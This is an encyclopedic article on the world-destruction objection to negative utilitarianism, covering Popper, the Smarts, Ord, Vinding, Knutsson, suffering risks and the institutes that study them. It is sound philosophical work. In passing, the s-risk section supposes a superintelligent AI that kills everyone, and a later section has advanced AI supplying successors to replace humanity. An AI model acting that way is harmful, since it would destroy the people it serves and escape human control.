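# The world-destruction argument against negative utilitarianism, and distrust of people who prioritise suffering

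## Negative utilitarianism, suffering-focused ethics and suffering risks

Negative utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to no more suffering than any other available act. It is a form of utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how it affects everyone's wellbeing. The older and much better-known classical utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to the greatest available sum of happiness minus suffering. Hardly any academic philosopher has defended the negative version, and most who discuss it do so because of one objection, the world-destruction argument. A world with nobody in it contains no suffering, so a negative utilitarian seems bound to approve of killing everyone, if someone could. The argument first appeared in a two-page note in a philosophy journal in 1958. It now has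 practical relevance too, because some of the people who try to influence how artificial intelligence develops give special priority to preventing suffering, and some of their colleagues have wondered how far to trust them.

### Popper's remark

The idea goes back to two endnotes in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that he saw no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He also objected to utilitarians putting pain and pleasure on a single scale, with pain as a negative amount of pleasure. He thought that pleasure cannot morally outweigh pain, and that one person's pleasure certainly cannot outweigh another person's pain. He proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness, and spreading unavoidable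 suffering, such as hunger in a food shortage, as equally as possible.

Popper called this a principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and listed it with two others: tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, and the fight against tyranny. His reasons were partly political. He thought a state that set out to maximise happiness was apt to become a benevolent dictatorship, because what makes people happy is much more a matter of taste than what makes them suffer.

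R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), named the view and raised the world-destruction argument against it, while granting that Popper had two other principles to set beside it. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later held in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that a charitable reader cannot take Popper for a negative utilitarian, and Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different versions of negative utilitarianism"), agrees that Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind. According to Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper replied that he supposed R. N. Smart's conclusion would follow if "minimise suffering" were taken as a criterion of right action, but that he had only offered a rule of thumb for policy. The theory therefore uses Popper's formula, but he did not endorse it. Ord could not name any mainstream philosopher, living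 or dead, who had supported it.

### Ranking outcomes and permitting acts

Ord wrote for friends in effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of these friends called themselves negative utilitarians, and he wanted to talk them out of it. He divides the theory into an axiology, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, and consequentialism, the claim that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome.

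Someone can accept a ranking of outcomes without accepting the consequentialist claim that we must always bring about the best one. Suppose that building a utopia required the forced suffering of innocent people. Someone might rank the finished utopia above every alternative and still think it wrong to build it that way. Ord points out that the plan would trouble us even if the utopia contained less suffering overall than the society it replaced, so the amount of suffering can't be what troubles us. The objection looks more like a side constraint, a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Duties can also require less than the best outcome. Many people think it good to make a contented neighbour happier, yet don't think anyone has a duty to do it. Negative utilitarianism allows neither exception, because it always requires the action with the highest-ranked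 outcome.

An example from Fricke shows how far the classical and negative rankings can differ. It involves two people, here called Ann and Ben, and three possible worlds. Each cell gives units of happiness, then units of suffering.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 6 |
| Ben | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Total happiness minus total suffering | −1 | 0 | 1 |
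| Total suffering | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A classical utilitarian picks World 3, where Ben's extra happiness makes up for Ann's misery. A negative utilitarian picks World 1, which the classical utilitarian ranks last. Fricke is drawn to a compromise that lets Ann's happiness compensate for her own suffering but ignores any surplus of Ben's. World 2 is best under that rule because Ann's suffering exceeds her happiness by only 2 units there, compared with 3 in World 1 and 4 in World 3.

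### Four strengths of the negative view

Taken strictly, the definition at the start fits only the purest form of negative utilitarianism, in which happiness has no value of its own. Ord distinguishes four strengths of the view, according to how much priority its theory of value gives to suffering.

According to absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Ord imagines a utopia of love and joy, free of suffering, whose people could lose almost everything good in their lives and be left with only muzak and potatoes. If nobody suffers from the change, the absolute view gives no reason to prevent it.

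Lexical negative utilitarianism also counts happiness, but holds that no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. In practice, happiness only decides between options that involve equal suffering. If someone in the utopia were going to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, it would be right, on this view, to reduce everyone's happiness to the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes to prevent it.

Under lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, happiness can outweigh a thorn prick, but no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering above a certain level, called the lexical threshold. Ord attributes a version of this view to the philosopher David Pearce, based on Pearce's remark that no amount of fun or happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

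Weak negative utilitarianism holds that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, but that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. If it counts ten times as much, then accepting 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness makes the world worse, even when the same person experiences both.

Fricke's example shows how the four views differ. The absolute and lexical views both rank World 1 first. Worlds 2 and 3 contain equal suffering, so the absolute view ranks them equally, while the lexical view prefers World 3 because it contains more happiness. On the threshold view, World 1 is best if the threshold lies between 5 and 6 units of suffering in one life, because only World 1 keeps Ann below it. If the threshold is higher, and suffering and happiness count equally below it, World 3 is best, as it is on the classical view. On the weak view, World 3 is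 best as long as a unit of suffering weighs less than three units of happiness. Above that rate, World 1 is better. A negative utilitarian who gives suffering only a little extra weight will therefore agree with a classical utilitarian in many cases.

Both of the gentler versions have a technical problem. Ord offers a continuity argument against thresholds. It starts with a long series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a large enough amount must outweigh agony, and there is no threshold. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds has to accept a break somewhere. Perhaps one of two nearly identical pains is infinitely worse than the other, or one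 more pinprick makes a set of pinpricks infinitely worse, or there is a ceiling on the value that extra happiness can add. Ord finds all of these very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one if they had to. The ceiling seems the least strange of the three, because people fairly commonly think that additional happy lives add less and less value, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. Diminishing value doesn't guarantee a ceiling, but it makes one more plausible.

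The problem for the weak view is the meaning of "more". Fricke and Ord both ask what could make an amount of happiness equal to an amount of suffering before one gives the suffering extra weight. If someone judges that a film was worth a cold, wet run to the cinema, it is hard to see what grounds anyone could have for telling them that it would really have taken ten such films. Ord thinks the only workable unit is how much each experience adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing. But measured that way, the weak view implies that some trades that leave everyone better off are wrong.

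A classical utilitarian can look like a negative utilitarian, so someone's choice of charity does not show which theory they hold. Classical utilitarians may believe, as an empirical matter, that relieving suffering usually does more good for a given effort than adding happiness. Ord considers this belief perfectly reasonable and thinks almost all classical utilitarians would agree with it.

### The wider family of suffering-focused views

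Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not they also include other duties and prohibitions. Its adherents include negative utilitarians and many people who reject utilitarianism outright, and they hold these views for quite different reasons.

Some suffering-focused views start from the question of who should exist. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe the intuition that we should make people happy rather than make happy people. Someone with this intuition would help a million people now in pain rather than create ten million new happy people. A related position, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. DiGiovanni notes in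 *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that someone can hold the Asymmetry without thinking that relieving suffering takes priority over making existing people happier. Holding it also doesn't commit them to thinking that death does no harm to those already alive.

Others start from how bad the worst experiences are. Sotala and Gloor suggest that some duty-based moralities may ban torture absolutely because of a conviction that nothing can make up for it. They also find in Epicureanism and Buddhism the idea that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, so that pleasure helps mainly by driving out discomfort and craving. Ord says that neither Buddhism nor Schopenhauer is even consequentialist, despite their concern with suffering.

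Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. It often recommends the same acts as a focus on suffering, and people confuse the two. To tell them apart, Ord asks whether you would rather spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor pain or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who leans towards the wretched person cares, at least in part, about the worst off, and not only about suffering.

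These differences matter because the world-destruction argument applies only to views that rank an empty world as the best outcome and also require people always to bring about the best outcome. Prioritarians needn't accept the ranking, and people who believe in a duty never to kill don't accept the requirement. Saying that suffering comes first doesn't commit a person to either.

### Suffering risks and extinction risks

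An extinction risk is a risk that humanity, or all sentient life, ceases to exist. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond what has existed on Earth. The idea of an s-risk depends on how large the future might be. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, a tiny fraction of lives in terrible conditions would add up to more suffering than has occurred in all of history.

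A future can therefore be mostly happy and still contain an outcome the term describes. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them across all the lives there will ever be. A classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two in exchange for a larger amount of happiness, but would want to avoid the third under all circumstances. DiGiovanni uses a different test, from earlier work by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which requires the suffering to be "cosmically significant". In his talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), Max Daniel explains that this means significant relative to the suffering one should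 expect in the future anyway. That is a stricter test if one expects the future to contain a lot of suffering.

Work to reduce extinction risk can leave suffering risks unchanged, and vice versa. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel gives the example of disaster shelters, which might lower the risk of extinction by keeping some people alive through a catastrophe, but do little to change how much suffering the survivors' descendants create or endure. His opposite example, which he calls a toy one, is a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts itself down after a thousand years. An AI that is going to kill everyone will have done so long before then, so the guarantee hardly helps against extinction, but it would cut short any suffering that the AI would otherwise continue for millions of years.

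The choice is harder when an intervention lowers one risk but raises the other. Sotala and Gloor expect people with different values to choose differently in such cases, and they recommend looking for work that reduces either risk without increasing the other. One candidate is work on fail-safe measures, which are meant to make the outcome less bad if AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) fails.

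### The organisations

Much of this vocabulary comes from one small group of institutions. The Foundational Research Institute began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, in July 2013 according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. Sotala and Gloor wrote their paper there, and Daniel gave his talk on its behalf. The published version of the talk, in a passage revised in 2019, describes the institute as committed to "a family of different views" called suffering-focused ethics, so its official position was not negative utilitarianism alone.

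In March 2020 the institute, which had moved to London, became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), and its staff stopped using the Effective Altruism Foundation's name except for the legal entities behind it. By its own account, it has operated as an independent British charity since the end of 2021, with some continuing support from the Foundation. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the executive director left, followed by a new research director, while Tristan Cook stayed on as managing director. The centre was seeking $400,000 for 2026, mainly for research on how malicious personas arise in language models and how to keep powerful AI systems out of catastrophic conflict. It also advertised a summer research fellowship for 2026.

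Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation, in 2020. Both have written at length on suffering-focused ethics. DiGiovanni takes the usual division of suffering risks by cause from Baumann: some are by-products of other goals, some are inflicted on purpose, and some arise in nature with no agent involved.

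## The case that the argument refutes negative utilitarianism

R. N. Smart needed only one paragraph to state the argument. In *Negative Utilitarianism* he imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. He admitted that the example was fanciful, though less so in 1958 than it would once have been. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An act is right if and only if it leads to no more suffering than any other available act.
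2. The ruler can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
3. If the ruler does not, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die.
4. So using the weapon leads to less suffering than anything else the ruler could do.
5. So, by the first premise, the ruler has a duty to use it.
6. But using it would be wicked.
7. So the first premise is false.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the first premise has to reject another one. The third is very modest, because Smart counts only the people alive on the day, and unborn generations would add to the total. The fourth step follows because a world without people contains no human suffering, and no alternative can contain less. But it assumes that nothing else suffers more as a result. Animals would survive a weapon that killed only humans, and new sentient life might evolve even after one that killed everything.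 Smart seems to have had the weapon that kills everything in mind by the end of the note, where he calls his "benevolent world-exploder" the saviour of the animals too.

He does not argue for the sixth premise. He assumes that we would all call the act wicked, and suggests that a utilitarian could explain why by pointing to the happiness in many of the lives the weapon would end. In a footnote he tries another explanation, that conscious experience is so remarkable that it is wrong to deny it to the unborn, but he finds the metaphysics of that feeling odd.

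Smart's argument does not depend on the weapon, since he makes the same point about ordinary murder. For a negative utilitarian, a painless killing benefits the victim by preventing all their future suffering. The victim's family may grieve and lose a breadwinner, and a society with no rule against murder might become chaotic and miserable. Smart thought that a consistent negative utilitarian could answer both problems, because mourning out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational and a state could license some killings while forbidding the rest. Even a somewhat painful killing could be justified, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people usually outweigh a brief pain. He concluded that negative utilitarianism is unconvincing on questions about ending life.

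Ord argues that, other things being equal, negative utilitarianism makes the death of one's own mother about as good as removing all suffering from the rest of her life and filling it with bliss. Her family would grieve, but they would grieve almost as much if she died later. He adds that, under the theory, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

Magnus Vinding answers Ord's essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. He objects to the word "good", since a negative utilitarian would call an early death at most less bad than the alternative. He also points to versions of the theory in which thwarting someone's wish to go on living is bad in itself. And he thinks a negative utilitarian would model health policy on Belgium and the Netherlands, with their access to pain relief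 and legal voluntary euthanasia, rather than on a failed state. His reply about healthcare seems right as far as policy goes. But Vinding grants that a version concerned only with felt suffering does rate a shorter life as less bad when we consider that life in isolation, which was Smart's point about the victim. The versions that count thwarted wishes avoid this conclusion by minimising something other than felt suffering.

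### Earlier and later versions

Smart's version was the first in English, but Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) traces the idea to *Fyra dygder* ("Four virtues"), a 1955 Swedish book by Ingemar Hedenius. Hedenius raised it against his own theory, under which no good can make up for certain evils. Knutsson lists Mario Bunge, David Heyd, Torbjörn Tännsjö, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among the later philosophers who endorse the argument.

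Arrhenius and Bykvist also describe themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". Vinding cites this remark against Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported the theory, and he also names John Watkins, Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger, among others, as supporters. Arrhenius and Bykvist can belong to the family and still endorse the objection because they defend something close to the weak view, which doesn't always lead to Smart's conclusion.

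R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, gave the best-known restatement in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He insists that "suffering" must mean misery involving actual pain, because otherwise almost any benefit could count as the removal of suffering. Founding a university, for example, would remove the unhappiness of ignorance. Even with that restriction, he argues, a negative utilitarian should approve of a "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder", who would prevent infinite future misery.

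He does not call this a refutation. He doubts that many people will accept a theory with such consequences, but allows that someone might find the principle attractive enough to accept it anyway. This fits his general view that an ultimate moral principle expresses an attitude, and that its defenders can clear up confusions but must ultimately rely on their readers' good feeling. If he is right, the argument can make negative utilitarianism very hard to believe without proving it false. How much it persuades someone depends on whether they are more certain that the ruler's act is wicked or that only suffering matters.

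Both Smart brothers kept part of Popper's idea. J. J. C. Smart recommends removing misery before promoting happiness as a rule of thumb, partly because people agree more readily about what is bad than about what is good. He remarks that Mill and Bentham might have disagreed about whether poetry is better than the game of pushpin, but both would have preferred a visit to the dentist to chronic toothache.

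### Popper's defence

Popper's reply that he had only offered a rule of thumb for policy does not defend negative utilitarianism. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which he says the state should leave happiness mainly to private initiative. Vinding thinks Ord makes Popper's position sound too modest. Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty, and described his three principles as the most important in humanitarian ethics. But Vinding agrees that Popper was not a utilitarian.

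Two of Popper's followers, H. B. Acton and John Watkins, offered a different defence in 1963, objecting that Smart had confused reducing suffering with eliminating it. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, answered that this was like denying that zero is a number. Tabatabaei (2026) recounts the exchange in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, a defence of Smart's argument. J. J. C. Smart was right about the theory as he and his brother defined it. If an act is right only when no alternative leads to less suffering, an act that leaves no suffering meets that condition. Acton and Watkins have a better case as readers of Popper, who asked for the least *avoidable* suffering for all and presumably had in mind people who would still be alive to benefit.

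R. N. Smart anticipated that Popper could appeal to his two other principles, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. Someone who blew up the world would presumably violate both. Smart replied first that these principles are not basic. We resist even a benevolent tyranny because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run after the explosion. His second reply was that even if the principles are basic, they conflict with minimising suffering in this case, and anyone who takes minimising suffering seriously should give it priority.

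The first answer has some support in Popper's text, because he described the fight against tyranny as an attempt to safeguard the other two principles, but it works less well for tolerance. The second answer assumes too much, because a person can take several basic principles seriously without giving one of them priority in every conflict, and a person who always gives priority to suffering is already a pure negative utilitarian. The argument therefore does not apply to Popper, but only because he did not hold the theory it is meant to refute.

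### Ending a paradise to spare a pinprick

Smart's ruler governs a world full of misery, and some readers may see at least some reason to end that world. In a stronger variant, which Knutsson calls Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise in which the only suffering still to come is a single pinprick. Someone could kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly, and on a strict negative utilitarian view, doing so would be right.

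David Pearce, whom Ord counts as a threshold negative utilitarian, discusses the case in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*. He finds it more troubling than the original, which he thinks a negative utilitarian can answer by pointing out that nobody could plan the end of all life without causing distress. In the pinprick case, a negative utilitarian might reply that a pinprick is mere pain, without the emotional distress that makes pain into suffering. Pearce considers this reply ad hoc because it requires a cut-off between pain and suffering. He asks who would set the cut-off and whether the fate of the world should depend on where it falls.

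A negative utilitarian could also complain that talk of pinpricks trivialises a view that is really about horrors that happen every day. Pearce sympathises but doesn't think the complaint makes the theory coherent again. The remaining option is to accept the conclusion, which almost everyone would treat as a reductio ad absurdum. But Pearce questions how much our revulsion proves, since natural selection shaped our moral intuitions to spread our genes, not to track moral truth.

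Pearce offers a matching case against classical utilitarianism. Imagine a world whose pleasures and pains balance exactly. One more pinprick tips the total below zero, and a classical utilitarian who could end the world should apparently do so. The match isn't perfect, though, because most of the reason to end the balanced world comes from the enormous suffering already in it, whereas the pinprick is the only thing wrong in the paradise.

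Vinding replies to Ord's rose-thorn case, in which the people of the utopia lose their great joys but survive. He thinks the case gets much of its force from starting in the utopia, so that preventing the pinprick means destroying something. He suggests starting with no world and choosing which of two to create: one that is blissful apart from a moment of pain, or one whose people are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. Choosing the second no longer seems clearly wrong to him, because it has no victims. It would be awkward for Ord to object, since he co-wrote a paper with Nick Bostrom on eliminating status quo bias from ethics.

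Starting from an empty universe probably does weaken Ord's intuition for many readers. It does much less to weaken the intuition about Paradise with Suffering, whose inhabitants already exist and will die if someone spares them the pinprick. The empty starting point removes the killing, which was much of what made the example disturbing.

### Which versions the argument reaches

Some versions of the theory lead to destruction in both cases and others in only one. Let S be the suffering that the future would contain, H the happiness it would contain, D the suffering that destruction would cause, and w the weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. If the world continues, its future is worth H − wS. If someone destroys it, all that remains to count is −wD. So destruction ranks higher when

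w(S − D) > H.

Suppose S = 100, H = 300 and D = 1. On the classical view, where w = 1, the left side is 99 and the right side is 300, so the world should continue. On the weak view, destroying the world becomes the better option once w passes 300/99, or about 3.03. Counting suffering double would still favour letting the world continue, but counting it tenfold would favour destroying it. The threshold rises with the amount of happiness in the future. If H were 3,000, even a tenfold weight would favour letting the world continue.

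On the absolute view, H doesn't count, so destruction ranks higher whenever D is smaller than S. The lexical view gives the same ranking, because happiness only breaks ties and D and S are not tied. On both views, destruction would still rank higher if the weapon caused pain, as long as D stayed below 100. This is why Ord can write that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means".

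On the threshold view, the answer depends on how intense the suffering is as well as on the totals. If the 100 units consist entirely of mild aches, and suffering and happiness count equally below the threshold, the answer is the same as classical utilitarianism's. But if the future holds even one episode of suffering above the threshold, and destruction would prevent it without causing anything as bad, no amount of happiness can outweigh that suffering. The real world contains torture, so a threshold would have to be extremely high to avoid this result. Hedenius had good reason to worry about it, because his theory was roughly of this kind.

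For the paradise, let the pinprick be S = 0.001, with D = 0 and H = 300 as before. Destruction now ranks higher only if the weight exceeds 300,000.

| View | World with S = 100, H = 300, D = 1 | Paradise with one pinprick |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (w = 1) | Continue | Continue |
| Weak, w = 2 | Continue | Continue |
| Weak, w = 10 | Destroy | Continue |
| Threshold | Destroy, if this prevents suffering above the threshold | Continue |
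| Lexical | Destroy | Destroy |
| Absolute | Destroy | Destroy |

The pinprick variant is therefore more damaging than Smart's original but works against fewer views. It is a strong objection to the absolute and lexical views but has hardly any force against the other two.

Negative utilitarians could also respond by changing what their theory minimises. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) proposes a negative utilitarianism based on needs, including the need not to suffer, in order to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. This kind of change helps if killing people frustrates one of their needs, because even a painless death then adds to D.

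### Ord's objections to the theory of value

Ord has two further objections that do not involve destroying anything. He considers the first, the worse-for-everyone argument, his main argument against the theory. People constantly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time or stay hungry to see the end of a film. On common theories of wellbeing, such choices can improve their lives. Yet on the absolute and lexical views these trades are always wrong, and on the threshold view they are wrong if the suffering lies above the threshold.

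The weak view allows some trades of suffering for happiness but forbids others that benefit everyone concerned. If suffering counts tenfold, it forbids the earlier trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, both measured in wellbeing. Ord adds that we would have a duty to prevent the trade even if everybody wanted it. A weight below 2 would allow this trade, but it is easy to find another that it would forbid.

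Vinding doubts that the everyday examples show people accepting suffering purely for pleasure. People who sprint to the theatre may be avoiding the regret and embarrassment of arriving late, and people who go to the gym are partly preventing the suffering that comes with poor health. Even where someone does suffer purely for pleasure, the choice may be a mistake, as smoking often is. These trades benefit no one according to Buddhist and Epicurean theories of wellbeing. Vinding adds that people might refuse intense suffering even for a pleasure that a classical utilitarian considers ample compensation, in which case classical utilitarianism, rather than negative utilitarianism, would override what they want.

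His most interesting reply is that we could measure happiness and suffering by how intense they feel, and hold that suffering harms a person more than equally intense happiness benefits them. The weak view would then never forbid a trade that improved someone's wellbeing. This answers Ord, but it moves the extra weight from morality into the account of what is good for a person. Someone who then adds up everyone's wellbeing is doing what a classical utilitarian does, with a higher estimate of how much suffering harms us.

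The second objection is the continuity argument against thresholds, which uses a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick. Vinding answers that Ord assumes what he needs to prove, because saying that one pain is "finitely many times" as bad as another presupposes that real numbers can represent how bad pains are and that these numbers add up. Defenders of thresholds deny this. They can hold that some suffering is worse than any quantity of certain milder things without calling it infinitely worse or naming a sharp point where the change occurs.

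That is a fair criticism of Ord's wording, but the problem remains without numbers. If, for each pain in the series, enough people with the next milder pain would be worse than one person with that pain, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, then enough pinpricks are worse than agony. A defender of thresholds has to say that this fails at some step, or that there is no fact about exactly where it fails. Vinding mentions one possible threshold, between mild discomfort, which pleasure can outweigh, and genuine pain, which it can't. That seems less strange than Ord's talk of infinite differences suggests, though some pairs of very similar experiences will still fall on opposite sides of the line.

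### What the killing adds

Someone could accept or reject both of these objections without forming any opinion about killing. The destruction argument adds violence, which Knutsson considers an important part of its appeal, because phrases such as Ord's about violent means make negative utilitarians look like dangerous fanatics. Calling someone a dangerous fanatic is different from saying that their theory of value is implausible.

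A world could be empty because life never arose, because everyone decided not to have children, or because someone killed everybody. Heyd's version of the argument, as Knutsson points out, mentions only collective suicide and abstaining from procreation. A strict negative utilitarian welcomes the absence of suffering however it comes about. Many people would regret the loss of humanity in any of these cases, but "wicked" fits the killing far better than the others. So Smart's sixth premise is hard to deny partly because the ruler kills people who have not agreed to die.

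Tabatabaei argues that the danger is also practical, because people can slide from reducing suffering to eliminating those who suffer. The evidence ranges from everyday habits, such as cutting off a painful relationship, to religious movements that ended in mass suicide. The everyday cases are weak evidence, since cutting off a friend does not violate the friend's right to live. The movements are poor evidence about negative utilitarianism in particular, because by Tabatabaei's own account they pursued social justice and spiritual purity as well as relief from worldly suffering. Tabatabaei proposes adding principles such as a right to life, which would leave the priority of suffering in place.

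The violence makes the argument persuasive to people who are unmoved by Ord's other objections. A reader may see nothing wrong with a universe that lacks happiness nobody misses, and still be certain that killing everyone would be wrong. But this certainty is of limited use to critics who, like Ord, want to remain utilitarians and attack only the extra weight on suffering. On any utilitarian theory, killing is wrong only because of its effects on wellbeing. These critics must therefore explain why the ruler's act is wicked by appealing to the happiness it destroys, as R. N. Smart did.

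The explanation fails if the future is bleak enough. If H is 50 instead of 300 in the example above, the classical view also ranks destruction higher, since 99 is more than 50. J. J. C. Smart conceded in 1989 that a classical utilitarian as pessimistic as Schopenhauer could be a benevolent world exploder. Most of us would still call the ruler's act wicked in that case, and the loss of happiness can't be the reason.

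## The reply that other utilitarian theories face the same objection

A classical utilitarian could approve of killing everyone even without expecting a bleak future. If someone could painlessly kill us all and replace us with even slightly happier beings, the total of happiness minus suffering would go up, and a classical utilitarian would have a duty to do it unless something else would do more good. Dale Jamieson described a version of this replacement argument in 1984 in which the newcomers are only as happy as the people they replace. The total then stays the same, so a utilitarian "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive".

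Philosophers kept citing R. N. Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism for decades, but according to Knutsson they have barely mentioned Jamieson's argument since 1984. Knutsson writes for people choosing among theories in the spirit of utilitarianism, many of whom reject negative utilitarianism because of the world-destruction argument. He thinks this is a mistake, because similar arguments against classical utilitarianism are at least as persuasive.

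### Five cases

Knutsson collects five cases from earlier writers. Two count against the negative theory and three against the classical one.

| Case | What someone can do | Theory that makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
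| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when future suffering would otherwise exceed future happiness | Classical |
| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that total wellbeing rises, perhaps only slightly | Classical |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who have more wellbeing in total, perhaps only slightly more | Classical |

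J. J. C. Smart, who raised the original elimination case, conceded something like Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, but Knutsson points out that the case requires much less pessimism than Schopenhauer's. It could arise even if the people alive today are mostly happy, as long as the future as a whole contains more suffering than happiness.

Suboptimal Paradise is the counterpart of the pinprick case. In both, almost anyone would call the world wonderful, but a tiny shortfall is enough to justify killing everyone in it.

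Suboptimal Earth can be illustrated with the figures from the earlier example, in which the future held 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and the killing itself caused 1 unit of suffering. Suppose the replacements would have 350 units of happiness and 130 of suffering. On the classical view, leaving people alone is worth 200 and replacing them is worth 219 (350 − 130 − 1), so replacement is right. A negative utilitarian would rather leave people alone than replace them, because replacement raises total suffering from 100 to 131.

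### How often each theory recommends killing

A classical utilitarian might say that their theory at least recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that neither theory recommends it in every situation where someone could do it, and that only the classical theory recommends it in cases like the one just described. He adds that "fewer" has no clear meaning here until someone explains how to count possible situations.

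He is right about the counting, but his example helps negative utilitarianism less than it seems to. Anyone able to kill everyone and replace them could usually kill everyone and stop there, and a negative utilitarian would rank that above both other options. The negative theory looks milder only when killing without replacement is impossible. The theories also differ in what would justify the killing. For a strict negative utilitarian, preventing any future suffering is enough, while a classical utilitarian would require either that the future be bad on balance or that the killer have happier successors ready. Knutsson thinks opportunities to kill everyone with or without replacement are roughly equally likely to arise in the real world, partly because advanced AI could supply the successors.

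### Killing to prevent harm and killing to create happiness

Knutsson finds the classical cases worse mainly because of the purpose of the killing. We object least to killing when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder, or soldiers kill to stop further violence. A negative utilitarian can likewise describe killing everyone as a regrettable act that prevents something worse. A classical utilitarian can't say this when the replacements suffer more than we would have, because the only gain is extra happiness. Knutsson doesn't think that is enough to justify such a serious act.

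But the vet's patient benefits from dying and the police officer's target threatens others, whereas most of the people Smart's ruler kills are neither in agony nor dangerous. Knutsson mentions a well-known counterexample to utilitarianism in which a sheriff frames and executes an innocent person to prevent riots. That is also killing to prevent harm, and most people find it appalling. Preventing harm is also a weak justification in Paradise with Suffering, where the harm is a pinprick. And some readers will care that the classical utilitarian leaves a flourishing world behind, while the negative utilitarian leaves an empty one. So a person could reasonably find either theory's cases worse, and a critic need not share Knutsson's preference.

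Knutsson also considers whether a vivid picture of the future could make the killing easier to accept. Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the philosophers who endorse the world-destruction argument, has written warmly about humans making way for better successors, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Tännsjö may well mean that humans would be replaced peacefully and gradually, but a classical utilitarian could use the same picture to defend killing and replacing them. A negative utilitarian could answer with a picture of future torture, or of how badly most animals already live. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, but agreed that hens in cages have terrible lives, rating them −8 and −7.

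If life on Earth is that bad overall, and stays that way, Traditional Utilitarian Elimination is no longer hypothetical. That supports Knutsson's claim that the two theories are in the same position, but it gives no reason to find negative utilitarianism less objectionable.

### Good habits and rules

Many utilitarians, following R. M. Hare, use their theory to judge acts but don't recommend using it to make everyday decisions, because people usually get the best results by following ordinary moral rules and developing a good character. Someone with those habits would never kill everyone, so a utilitarian might conclude that the objection has no practical force.

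Knutsson gives several reasons why this doesn't work. Under the theory, killing everyone is still right if it would have the best results, even if a person with good habits couldn't bring themselves to do it. The best habits also differ from person to person, and it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be ready to kill everyone if enough wellbeing were at stake. And if people should ever calculate the consequences of an act, a decision about the whole future is an obvious time to do it.

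If the appeal to habits helps classical utilitarianism, it helps negative utilitarianism just as much. Defenders of either theory can argue that other people would sense something wrong with a person who was open to killing everyone, and would be less willing to work with that person.

### Critics who reject both theories

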